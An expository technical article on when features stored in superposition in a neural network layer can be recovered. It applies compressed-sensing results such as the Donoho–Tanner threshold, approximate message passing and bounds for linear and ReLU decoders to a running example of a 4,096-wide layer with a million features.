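# Sparsity thresholds beyond which superposed features become unrecoverable

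## Features, directions and sparsity in one layer

A neural network computes its output in layers. For each piece of input, such as a word in a sentence, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The length of this list, d, is the layer's width, which is in the thousands for a large language model. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the input these numbers represent, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, and call those properties features. A layer can represent many more than d features, provided only a few are active (nonzero) on any one input. If too many are active, no method can recover their values from the activations. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, predicts how many is too many.

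### Activations as a sum of directions

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third without insisting on it. The mathematics needs only a looser definition, in which a feature is a property of the input whose value the layer is supposed to carry.

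The standard model of how a layer carries features is linear. Feature i has a fixed vector aᵢ in the d-dimensional space of activations, its feature direction, and a value zᵢ that depends on the input. The activation vector x is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, or x = Az for short.

Here m is the number of features and A, the dictionary, is the d × m matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use this equation in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to state the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that language models store features this way. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input. For example, whether a text is in French is a very nonlinear function of its letters.

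Some direct evidence supports the additive picture. In word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) showed an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the first two pictures added up to roughly the activations for the third, and the same held for photographs of a cat and a dog. These are small tests, and the results of such tests can depend on choosing the right features. For example, in a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, linear read-outs failed to recover whether a square was black or white. Neel Nanda, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, reports that they succeed once the feature is "my colour" or "the opponent's colour".

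### Overlap and interference

A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of features, m, is greater than d, some feature directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

The overlap can be small. By the Welch bound, at least one pair among m directions of length 1 has an inner product of size √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) or more, which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. In a wide layer, that is a few hundredths or less. The number of directions that fit into the space grows exponentially with d if they can overlap by a fixed small amount.

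Superposition is easily confused with polysemanticity, which interpretability researchers noticed earlier. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, but this alone does not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, however, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron.

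What superposition costs is interference. The obvious way to read feature i is to take the inner product of x with its direction. For directions of length 1 this gives

⟨aᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the correct value and the sum is the interference. Only active features contribute to the interference, however many directions overlap, so sparsity greatly reduces it. If the directions are random, each active feature of value 1 adds an error of typical size 1/√d with a random sign, so k of them together add an error of about √(k/d).

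### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case that shows the main effects has two dimensions and three features. Take

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

In this example, the three feature directions are vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, so any two have inner product −1/2. The feature values are zero or positive. A decoder is any procedure that estimates the feature values from activations. The decoder here takes the inner product of the activations with each direction, then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

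Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Then x = (1, 0), the three inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. The decoder returns (1, 0, 0), which matches the original feature values exactly. By symmetry, it also exactly recovers any other single active feature, at any strength.

With features 1 and 2 both at value 1, x = (1/2, √3/2) and the inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The decoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the correct features at half their values. If the two features instead have values s and t, their inner products are s − t/2 and t − s/2, so the decoder returns 0 for a feature at most half as strong as the other.

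The true values can still be recovered if at most two features are active. The three directions sum to zero, so two sets of feature values give the same x exactly when they differ by the same constant in all three entries. Subtracting the smallest entry of any non-negative solution from every entry then gives the true values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) presents the same arrangement as a colour scheme, with the three directions standing for red, green and blue. A medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), falls on the same point of the plane as a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0). Allowing only colours that mix at most two primaries removes the ambiguity.

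Setting all three features to 1 gives x = (0, 0), the same point as an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart, however much computation it uses. The limit for this dictionary is therefore one active feature for exact reading with the ReLU decoder, and two for a decoder that looks for the sparsest explanation. The second limit requires non-negative values. If negative values are allowed, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same point, so two active features can no longer be uniquely recovered.

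### The compressed sensing problem

Compressed sensing is the general version of that problem. The goal is to recover a long unknown vector z from a short list of linear measurements, x = Az. With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many vectors fit, but if z has few nonzero entries, it may be the only sufficiently sparse one. Finding the fitting vector with the fewest nonzero entries is computationally intractable in general. The standard method, basis pursuit, instead finds the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), which linear programming can do quickly.

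Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed in the mid-2000s that this often gives the exact answer. Garg and colleagues restate the result: for some matrices A, on the order of k log(m/k) measurements are enough to recover every z with at most k nonzero entries. The next section gives the sharp form of this threshold. The terms carry over to a layer as follows.

| Compressed sensing | A layer of a network |
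| --- | --- |
| unknown sparse vector z | feature values on one input |
| length of z | number of features, m |
| number of nonzero entries of z | number of active features, k |
| measurement matrix A | dictionary of feature directions |
| measurements x | activations |
| number of measurements | width of the layer, d |
| recovery algorithm | decoder |

The match is worst in the row for A, because whoever runs the recovery algorithm in compressed sensing knows the matrix, but in a network training produces the matrix and nobody knows what it is. Klindt and colleagues also point out this difference.

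The idea reached neural networks through text embeddings. In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) noted that the sum of a document's word vectors is a set of linear measurements of its word counts, and they recovered the words from that sum by basis pursuit. The features in their work were words, and the dictionary was known. Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the comparison with compressed sensing for features in superposition inside a layer.

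Elhage and colleagues proved a lower bound on the width d that their toy model needs. The model compresses a vector z of m features into a d-dimensional vector x = Az, then rebuilds z with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU. If it rebuilds every k-sparse z to within a small error, and A roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors (the restricted isometry property), then d must be at least of order k log(m/k). The proof turns the toy model into a compressed sensing algorithm by keeping its k largest outputs and then solving for their exact values, so the known lower bound for compressed sensing also applies to the toy model. The theorem limits how many features can be superposed, but it doesn't show that a one-layer decoder can come close to that limit.

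They also listed the differences between compressed sensing and the toy model. Compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for each vector, while the toy model has one layer. Training picks the toy model's matrix and often drops some features to make others easier to read, and the features differ in how much they matter to the loss. Compressed sensing also measures sparsity by the number of nonzero entries, k, while the toy model fixes the probability p that each feature is active, which changes how the bound scales. If k is fixed, the bound lets the number of features m grow exponentially with the width d. If p is fixed instead, k is about pm, so d must be of order m·p·log(1/p) and m can grow only in proportion to d, though with a factor that rises as features get rarer.

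Both settings also show abrupt transitions. In compressed sensing, recovery goes from almost certain to almost impossible over a narrow range of sparsity. In the toy model, a feature goes from having no direction to having one. Elhage and colleagues called the parallel "suspicious" but could not connect the two transitions, because the first concerns the recovery of a whole vector and the second concerns a single feature. They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

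### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's dictionary is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that they train on a large sample of activations from one layer. It turns x into a long list of unit values, ẑ = ReLU(Ux + b), and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Dẑ + c. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to bring x̂ close to x while a penalty keeps most of the units at zero. If this works, the columns of D approximate the feature directions and ẑ approximates the feature values. The average number of active units per token (a word or part of a word) is the SAE's L0. Klindt and colleagues describe the formula for ẑ as a shortcut that replaces a fresh optimisation for every input with one fast learned step. It is the same kind of decoder as the ReLU decoder in the plane, with trained weights. The researcher picks the number of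 units beforehand, so an SAE with a million units is no evidence that the layer has a million features.

### What "recoverable" can mean

People who call superposed features recoverable may mean that the activations contain enough information to determine the feature values. This is true if no two sets of feature values that can occur produce the same activation vector x. It depends on the dictionary and the inputs, not on the decoder.

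Or they may mean that a particular decoder can extract the information. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features stored in a single number, x = z₁ − z₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The decoder that returns ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) errs only when both features are on. It leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, and this fraction approaches zero as the features get rarer. The best linear decoder explains half of the variance at every p. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to a stated tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. A poor score for a linear read-out is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

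In a stronger sense, features are recoverable if an observer who has only the activations can learn the dictionary. This can fail even where decoding with the right dictionary is perfect. Suppose that, in the earlier example of three directions in the plane, every input has two active features of varying strength. If we rotate all three directions by 20 degrees, they still divide the plane into three sectors, and every point is a non-negative combination of the two directions that border its sector. The wrong dictionary therefore reconstructs every activation perfectly, with never more than two active features. Only the distribution of the points could reveal the error. For instance, if inputs with a single active feature were common, many points would lie along three rays in the true directions. Shi and colleagues call this kind of success identification and grade it separately from accessibility.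 The classical compressed sensing theorems concern decoding by someone who already has A, so they do not address how to learn A.

### Notation and a running example

The discussion below relies mainly on two ratios. The undersampling ratio δ = d/m is the number of dimensions per feature, and the load ρ = k/d is the number of active features per dimension. Notation conflicts badly across the sources, so readers who consult them should check what the letters mean first.

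| Source | Width | Features | Active | Feature values | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Here, and Garg and colleagues | d | m | k | z | x |
| Elhage and colleagues | m | n | (1 − S)n on average | x | h |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | d | n | k | x | h |
| Shi and colleagues | m | d | k | f | h |
| Klindt and colleagues | M | N | K | z | y |
| Arora and colleagues | d | N | k | x | z |

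The word "decoder" is also confusing. The SAE literature calls the step from activations to unit values the encoder, but here it counts as a decoder because it is meant to undo what the layer did to the features.

The running example is a layer of width d = 4,096 with m = 1,000,000 features. The width is realistic for a language model with several billion parameters, but the number of features is an assumption, since nobody has counted them. With these numbers δ is about 0.0041, or 244 features per dimension, and by the Welch bound some pair of unit-length directions must overlap by at least 0.0156. The example doesn't fix the number of active features, k, but k = 100 illustrates the scale. The load is then about 0.024, one feature in ten thousand is active, and there are roughly 10⁴⁴² possible sets of active features. With random directions and active values of 1, reading a feature with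 a plain inner product typically gives an error of about 0.16. Some of the nearly one million inactive features will have false readings several times that large.

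## The sharp threshold for sparse optimisation with known directions

Mathematicians know almost exactly how many active features basis pursuit can recover when the decoder knows every feature direction, the activations contain no noise, and the entries of the dictionary A are independent draws from a normal distribution. Real layers do not meet these conditions, so for them the threshold is a reference point, not a prediction. It is still the natural place to start, because a few lines of code can compute it for a given width and number of features.

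### Why the smallest ℓ1 norm is usually sparse

Given the activations x and the dictionary A, basis pursuit solves

minimise |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ| subject to Az = x.

In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) credit the method to Chen and co-authors, who drew on earlier work in geophysics. Writing each zᵢ as uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ and vᵢ non-negative, turns the method into a linear program that minimises the sum of all the uᵢ and vᵢ. If feature values cannot be negative, the vᵢ are unnecessary and the program minimises the sum of the feature values.

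The vectors z that satisfy Az = x form a flat set of dimension m − d. Minimising a norm over this set amounts to inflating that norm's ball around the origin until it first touches the set. The Euclidean ball is round and nearly always touches the set at a point with no zero coordinates, so minimising Euclidean length nearly always makes every feature active. The ℓ1 ball has corners on the coordinate axes (in three dimensions it is an octahedron). A point at a corner has one nonzero coordinate and a point on an edge has two, and since corners and edges stick out, the flat set tends to touch the ball there. Some other penalties, such as the sum of |zᵢ|ᵖ with p below 1, favour sparse vectors more strongly but make the problem non-convex. As Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) point out in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, p = 1 is the smallest power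 that keeps it convex.

### Faces that survive a projection

None of this guarantees that basis pursuit finds the right sparse vector. In *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, Donoho and Tanner (2005) treat recovery of the right vector as a question about the faces of the ℓ1 ball.

In m dimensions the ℓ1 ball has 2m corners, one on each side of each axis. Multiplying by A projects the ball into d dimensions and sends its corners to the feature directions and their negatives, ±aᵢ. A vector with k nonzero entries, scaled to an ℓ1 norm of 1, lies on a k-cornered face of the ball determined only by which features are active and their signs. If that face is still on the outside of the projected ball, no other vector with the same activations has an ℓ1 norm as small, and basis pursuit recovers the right one. If the face is now in the interior,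 some other combination of directions produces the same activations with a smaller ℓ1 norm, and basis pursuit returns a wrong answer.

The three directions at 120 degrees show this on a small scale. If values can have either sign, the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron, and its projection onto the plane is a regular hexagon with corners ±a₁, ±a₂ and ±a₃. All six corners of the octahedron survive, so basis pursuit recovers any single active feature. Of the twelve edges, only the six that join two features of opposite sign survive. The edge from a₁ to a₂ runs through the interior of the hexagon, because its midpoint lies halfway from the centre to the corner −a₃. For the feature values (1, 1, 0), basis pursuit therefore returns (0, 0, −1), which produces the same activations with an ℓ1 norm of 1 instead of 2. None of the eight triangular faces survives. Across all sign patterns, basis pursuit succeeds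 in 100% of cases for one active feature, 50% for two and none for three. If the values cannot be negative, a triangle with corners a₁, a₂ and a₃ replaces the hexagon. All three of its edges survive, so basis pursuit recovers any two active features.

The same count works in any dimension. Donoho and Tanner (2009) explain in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* that, for a fixed dictionary in general position, the fraction of k-sparse patterns that basis pursuit recovers equals the fraction of the corresponding faces that survive. They also state a limit theorem. If m, d and k grow together while the undersampling ratio δ = d/m and the load ρ = k/d stay fixed, the fraction of surviving faces tends to 1 when ρ is below a critical value that depends on δ, and to 0 when ρ is above it. This sudden drop in the success rate is the phase transition, and the curve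 of critical values is often called the Donoho–Tanner transition. At two features per dimension, the critical load is 0.385 for features of either sign and 0.558 for non-negative ones.

At finite m, the success rate drops steeply but not all at once. In simulations with δ = 0.4, it fell from 90% to 10% over a range of about 0.12 in the load when m was 200, and about 0.04 when m was 1,600. These ranges follow from the transition widths tabulated by Donoho and Tanner, who found that the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

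### The formula

The first expressions for the critical curve were built from the angles of high-dimensional polytopes and are laborious to evaluate. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, found a short formula that gives the same curve. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, put it in its most readable form. Let ε = k/m be the fraction of features that are active. Recovery succeeds with high probability if

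d/m > M(ε),

and fails with high probability if d/m < M(ε), where

M(ε) = min over τ ≥ 0 of { ε(1 + τ²) + (1 − ε) · 2[(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ)] }.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −τ. For non-negative features, the factor 2 becomes 1.

M(ε) is the answer to an easier problem, in which features don't overlap. Suppose we observe all m feature values directly, with independent normal noise of variance 1 added to each. Since most of the true values are zero, a sensible way to estimate them is soft thresholding, which moves every number towards zero by τ and sets it to zero if its absolute value was smaller than τ. For an active feature with a large value, the noise contributes 1 to the mean squared error and the shift contributes τ², which gives the factor 1 + τ². An inactive feature has an error only if the absolute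 value of the noise exceeds τ. The average square of the excess is the expression with the factor 2, since noise can exceed the threshold in either direction. If features are non-negative, the decoder can set every negative reading to zero, which halves this term.

A larger τ increases the error on active features and reduces it on inactive ones, so the best τ depends on the proportion of features that are active. M(ε) is the mean squared error per feature at the best τ, for worst-case active values. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari tabulate M(ε), which is 0.329 if one feature in ten is active and 0.061 if one in a hundred is. A layer therefore needs about 3.3 dimensions per active feature in the first case and 6.1 in the second.

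### Why a denoising error sets the threshold

The error in a noisy problem determines when exact recovery succeeds in a noiseless one. The two are linked by approximate message passing (AMP), a fast iterative algorithm that Donoho, Maleki and Montanari designed to match basis pursuit without solving a linear program.

The simplest estimate of the feature values is Aᵀx, the list of plain inner products. With random directions, the interference in them behaves like normal noise. Soft thresholding removes most of it from the inactive features. The next step is to subtract from x everything that the current estimate explains and to look at what is left. The remaining interference now comes only from the errors in the estimate, which are smaller than the original values, so a second round of thresholding can do better than the first. In symbols, AMP starts with the estimate ẑ at zero and the residual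 r equal to x, and repeats

ẑ ← η(ẑ + Aᵀr), then r ← x − Aẑ + (s/d) · r_previous,

where η is soft thresholding and s is the number of nonzero entries in the new ẑ. Its first pass is a single-pass decoder of the kind in a sparse autoencoder.

If σ² is the mean squared error per feature in the current estimate, the total over all features is mσ². Random projection spreads this total over d dimensions, so the interference on each reading has variance mσ²/d, or σ²/δ. Soft thresholding with the best τ reduces the mean squared error to at most M(ε) times this variance, so each round multiplies the error by at most M(ε)/δ. If M(ε) is less than δ, the error shrinks geometrically to zero. If M(ε) is greater than δ, the error cannot reach zero, because once the errors are tiny, every active value is large in comparison, which is the worst case that M(ε) describes. This is also why the threshold doesn't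 depend on how strong the active features are. With 100 active features in the running example, M(ε)/δ is 0.32, so ten rounds reduce the mean squared error to about a hundred-thousandth of its starting value.

This argument assumes that the interference in each round behaves like fresh noise. That is false for plain iterative thresholding, which leaves out the last term of the residual update. After the first round its errors depend on the dictionary, and it fails at a clearly lower load than basis pursuit. Including the last term cancels this dependence. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari derived the term from message-passing methods in statistical physics and coding theory, and checked by simulation that the error then follows the prediction. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) gave a rigorous analysis. The agreement with the polytope curve began as a numerical observation,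 and it surprised its discoverers because the derivation does not involve polytopes.

### The running example

For the layer with d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, solving M(ε) = δ gives a threshold of 373 active features, or 421 if the features are non-negative. The best τ in the first case is 2.9. Multiplying the formula by m converts it to a count of dimensions. Each active feature needs 1 + τ² = 9.4 dimensions, about 3,500 in total, and the nearly one million inactive features together need the other 590 or so.

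The formula also gives the width needed to recover a given number of active features. For 100 active features out of a million, a layer needs a width of about 1,310, or about 1,200 if the features are non-negative. The 4,096-wide layer is roughly three times as wide.

When there are many features per dimension, a simpler expression is nearly as good:

k ≈ d / (2 ln(m/d)).

In other words, each active feature needs about 2 ln(m/d) dimensions, which is 11 in the running example. Donoho and Tanner proved in their 2005 paper that this is the correct limit as δ goes to zero, both for features of either sign and for non-negative ones, although at moderate δ the two curves are well apart. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so it has little influence on the threshold:

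| Features, m (width 4,096) | Threshold, either sign | Threshold, non-negative | d / (2 ln(m/d)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 600 | 727 | 641 |
| 1,000,000 | 373 | 421 | 373 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 170 | 180 | 165 |

Increasing the number of features, m, from a million to a billion lowers the threshold by little more than half. This helps because nobody knows m for a real layer. A tenfold error in m changes the threshold far less than a tenfold error in the number of active features changes the load.

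The limit theorem assumes that δ stays fixed as the dimensions grow, but Donoho and Tanner showed that the same curve remains valid when m/d grows without limit, as long as the logarithm of m stays small compared with d. The curve should therefore apply to a layer with 244 features per dimension, where the logarithm of m is about 14 and d is 4,096.

The steepness of the drop at this size is less certain, because the measured widths come from layers with δ between 0.2 and 0.8. Extrapolating from them gives a standard width of about 3 active features if the width scales with m, and about 18 if it scales with d. Either way, the success rate would fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of active features increases across a range of a few dozen around 373.

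### Almost every pattern, or every pattern

The threshold of 373 is a typical-case guarantee. Below it, the fraction of activity patterns that basis pursuit gets wrong tends to zero, but there are so many patterns that it can still get an enormous number wrong. A worst-case guarantee requires every face with k corners to survive the projection, which lowers the threshold. At two features per dimension, Donoho and Tanner put the worst-case load at 0.089 for features of either sign and 0.134 for non-negative ones, less than a quarter of the typical-case values.

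For small δ they give the worst-case threshold as approximately

k ≈ d / (2e ln(m/(d√π))),

with 2√π in place of √π for non-negative features. The leading constant is e ≈ 2.7 times less favourable than in the typical case. In the running example this works out at 153 active features, or 178 if they are non-negative. Both figures are too high, because the approximation approaches the true curve slowly from above.

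The worst-case guarantee matters when an opponent can choose the pattern. In error correction, one of Donoho and Tanner's applications, a malicious opponent who knows the code might pick the errors that do the most damage. Ordinary text isn't chosen to defeat a dictionary, so the typical-case guarantee is usually the better guide for a layer. However, that guarantee weights all patterns equally, while real features tend to occur together.

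The best-known worst-case guarantee is the restricted isometry property, which Elhage and colleagues assumed in their lower bound on the width of the toy model. A dictionary has this property at sparsity s, with distortion η, if

(1 − η)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + η)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most s nonzero entries. The difference between two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the property holds at s = 2k with η below 1, then two different k-sparse vectors can never produce the same activations. If η is small enough, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector, and does so robustly. Advani and colleagues review these results. A random dictionary has the property once d is of order (k/η²) log(m/k), which has the same form as the sharp threshold but a worse constant.

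Restricted isometry is sufficient for recovery, but not necessary. Advani and colleagues note that large random matrices often violate it and still give good recovery. In the running example, the threshold is 373 active features, so the difference between two sparse vectors can involve 746. By their formula, the largest relative change in length for a random subspace of that dimension is about √(746/4,096), or 43%. That is for a typical set of 746 features, and the worst set has an even larger change. The isometry theorems require distances to be nearly preserved, so they guarantee nothing at this point. Yet basis pursuit recovers almost every pattern with slightly fewer than 373 active features. A restricted isometry calculation can therefore show that a layer is safe, but if it fails to, the layer may well be safe anyway.

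### Simulations and other derivations

The largest test is by Donoho and Tanner, who solved 2,948,000 linear programs in 16,984 different settings, using 6.8 years of processor time. The vectors had 200, 400 or 1,600 entries, and a trial was a success if the answer matched the true vector to six digits. They ran 1,000 trials per setting for Gaussian matrices. At 200 entries, the load at which half the trials succeeded differed from the theoretical curve by 0.004 to 0.011. At 1,600 entries, the difference was below 0.002. Most of the experiment used other kinds of random matrix, whose transitions moved towards the same curve as the problems grew.

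Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari tested AMP separately, running it 1,000 times at each combination of parameters. With one entry in a hundred nonzero, the formula predicts that d/m must exceed 0.061. The ratio at which half the runs succeeded was 0.0061 higher than that for vectors of length 1,000 and 0.0045 higher for length 2,000. The algorithm therefore needed 7 to 10% more measurements than the limit, and the gap was smaller for the longer vectors. None of these simulations used the running example's million features and δ of 0.004, so the figure of 373 relies on the theorems.

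Amelunxen and colleagues reached the threshold by a third route, which explains why it is so sharp. The changes to z that leave the activations the same form a random subspace of dimension m − d. Basis pursuit fails if this subspace shares a nonzero vector with the cone of changes that do not increase the ℓ1 norm. Two random subspaces of an m-dimensional space usually meet only at the origin if their dimensions add up to less than m. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that a cone behaves almost like a subspace whose dimension is the cone's "statistical dimension" (the mean squared length of a standard normal vector after projection onto the cone). Recovery therefore succeeds when d is larger than the cone's statistical dimension. For a vector with k nonzero entries out of m, this dimension is very nearly m · M(k/m), which is about 4,096 for 373 active features out of a million. Amelunxen and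 colleagues compared the theory with simulations on vectors of length 100 and 600, using 50 trials per point. Their general bound on the width of the transition is loose for very undersampled problems. For 99% confidence, it allows about 7√m dimensions on each side, which is 7,000 in the running example and more than the dimension of the whole layer.

Statistical physics gives the same curve. Advani and colleagues treat the ℓ1 norm as the energy of a physical system with random interactions and find its lowest-energy state by the replica method, which is not fully rigorous. The equations have one kind of solution with zero recovery error and another with nonzero error, and the boundary between them is the Donoho–Tanner transition. They tested the predicted boundary on vectors of length 500, solving 50 linear programs at each point of a grid with steps of 0.01 in both δ and ε. Outside a narrow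 band around the boundary, all 50 trials succeeded on one side and all 50 failed on the other.

Unlike the count of surviving faces, the replica calculation also describes what happens after exact recovery fails. The probability of exact recovery drops abruptly at the threshold, but the error rises continuously from zero as the load passes it, and more slowly if many of the active values are close to zero. A layer slightly over the threshold would therefore give slightly wrong feature values.

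Far above the threshold, the estimates are poor. In one of their experiments, 100 of 500 features were active, with values of 1 or −1, in 100 dimensions, where the threshold is about 24 active features. According to the theory, each estimate is distributed like the true value plus normal noise of variance 1.06, soft-thresholded at 1.43, and 2,000 trials matched this. This implies that basis pursuit gives a nonzero value to about 35 of the 100 active features and about 66 of the 400 inactive ones.

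## How the threshold changes with the decoder

The threshold of 373 active features applies to basis pursuit, which solves a new optimisation problem for every input. For a decoder that makes a single pass, like that of a sparse autoencoder, the limit in the same layer is about 62. A purely linear map does worse, and a decoder with unlimited computing power could in principle recover thousands. Each of these limits is lower, in one case by a factor of ten, if the decoder has to work for every possible pattern of active features instead of almost all of them.

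### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the claim that x = Az. Linear accessibility adds that a linear map can recover the feature values to within a tolerance ε. This means that each feature i has a fixed vector bᵢ, called its probe, for which ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ differs from zᵢ by less than ε on every allowed input. Researchers have often treated the two claims as one. For example, Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can select a feature through its weights.

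A feature's probe can point in a different direction from the feature. If a layer carries only two features, with directions 45 degrees apart, a probe perpendicular to the second direction reads the first feature exactly. Garg and colleagues add the same long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The feature directions are then nearly parallel to one another, as are the probes, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the feature it reads. The features remain readable because the only requirement is that ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is close to 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise. The construction needs long vectors, because if all the vectors have length 1 and the tolerance is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction.

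### The floor under any linear map

The numbers cᵢⱼ = ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an m × m matrix C. If every feature were read exactly, C would be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But C is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d. A linear map therefore cannot read more than d features exactly, however sparse they are.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, turn this into a lower bound on interference. For any dictionary and any choice of probes, if every cᵢᵢ equals 1, the average square of the other entries is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is the square of the Welch bound. They also measured seven random dictionaries, each with its best linear probes, and found average interference within 0.05% of the lower bound, so a better arrangement of directions could hardly reduce that average.

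Linear decoders recover almost nothing, as measured by squared error, when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder's squared error, summed over all m features, is at least m − d times the variance of one feature. In the running example, this decoder can explain at most 0.4% of the variance. Plain inner products do worse, with a mean squared error per feature about 243 times the feature's variance, because a small error on each of a million mostly inactive features adds up.

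Those small errors matter much less if the goal is to identify which features are active. With 100 active features of value 1, the reading for an inactive feature typically has a magnitude of 0.16 or less, and the reading for an active one is roughly 1. If every reading is within 1/2 of the true value, a cutoff of 1/2 separates the two groups. The figures below for linear maps use this tolerance.

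### Reading every pattern takes a width of order k²

The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest overlap |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| between two different unit-length directions. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the interference on any reading is at most kμ. Plain inner products therefore succeed on every pattern if kμ is below the tolerance ε. Random directions have a coherence of order √((log m)/d), so a width of order k² log m is enough for fixed ε, which is the upper bound of Garg and colleagues.

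In the running example, there are 500 billion pairs of features, and the largest overlap among random directions is about 0.11. The coherence argument then guarantees recovery of only 4 active features, since 5 × 0.11 exceeds 1/2. Even if all overlaps were as small as the Welch bound allows, 0.0156, it would guarantee only 32. In general, the number it can guarantee grows no faster than order √d, as Shi and colleagues point out. This limit on the argument does not by itself rule out a better linear decoder.

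In their main result, Garg and colleagues prove that any dictionary, with any probes, needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

1. Suppose one probe responds to 2k other features with a strength above ε/k. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active then gives a false reading above ε, so no probe can have that many strong responses.
2. C has rank at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
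3. Draw a graph with a node for each feature and an edge between each interfering pair. Every group of that size contains an edge, and by Turán's theorem a graph with this property has many edges in total. There are enough of them that some probe must respond strongly to 2k features, which step 1 forbids.

The upper and lower bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k. Under both, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d for a fixed k, so the limit comes from features being active together. The lower bound, as Shi and colleagues restate it, requires a tolerance below 1/2 and k at most of order log m, and log m is only about 14 in the running example.

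### What a bias and a ReLU add

A bias and a ReLU can set the small false readings on inactive features to exactly zero. This greatly reduces squared error and allows three features in a plane to be read exactly when only one is active at a time. But neither operation can reverse the order of two readings of the same feature. If a feature reads higher on an input where it is inactive than on one where it is active, no bias can separate the two cases. Garg and colleagues use this to extend their lower bound to any increasing activation function, for features with values 0 and 1, so the width still has to grow almost as k².

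Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for this decoder when it uses plain inner products and each feature has its own bias. For each feature, the test adds up the sizes of the k largest positive overlaps with other directions and the k − 1 largest negative ones. The decoder correctly identifies every set of up to k active features if and only if, for every feature, this sum is less than the squared length of the feature's direction. This condition is easy to check for a given dictionary, unlike the restricted isometry property. In the running example, random directions pass the test for up to about 6 active features.

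The best dictionaries for this purpose are equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps by exactly the Welch bound. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the limit for these frames is about half the reciprocal of that overlap, or roughly √d/2 when features far outnumber dimensions. The limit would be 32 in the running example, but no real-valued frame has exactly those dimensions, because the reciprocal would have to be an odd whole number and here it is 64.13.

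Separate probes might do better than plain inner products, but the floor on average interference limits them too. If each probe is rescaled so that cᵢᵢ = 1, a cut can work on every pattern only if the k − 1 largest absolute values among the off-diagonal entries in each row of C sum to less than 1. The squares of the off-diagonal entries in a row can then total at most (m − 1)/(k − 1)². The floor requires this total to average at least (m − d)/d across rows, which is 243 in the running example. These conditions are incompatible once k exceeds 65, so no dictionary of this size can handle every pattern of 66 active features, whatever linear probes and biases are used.

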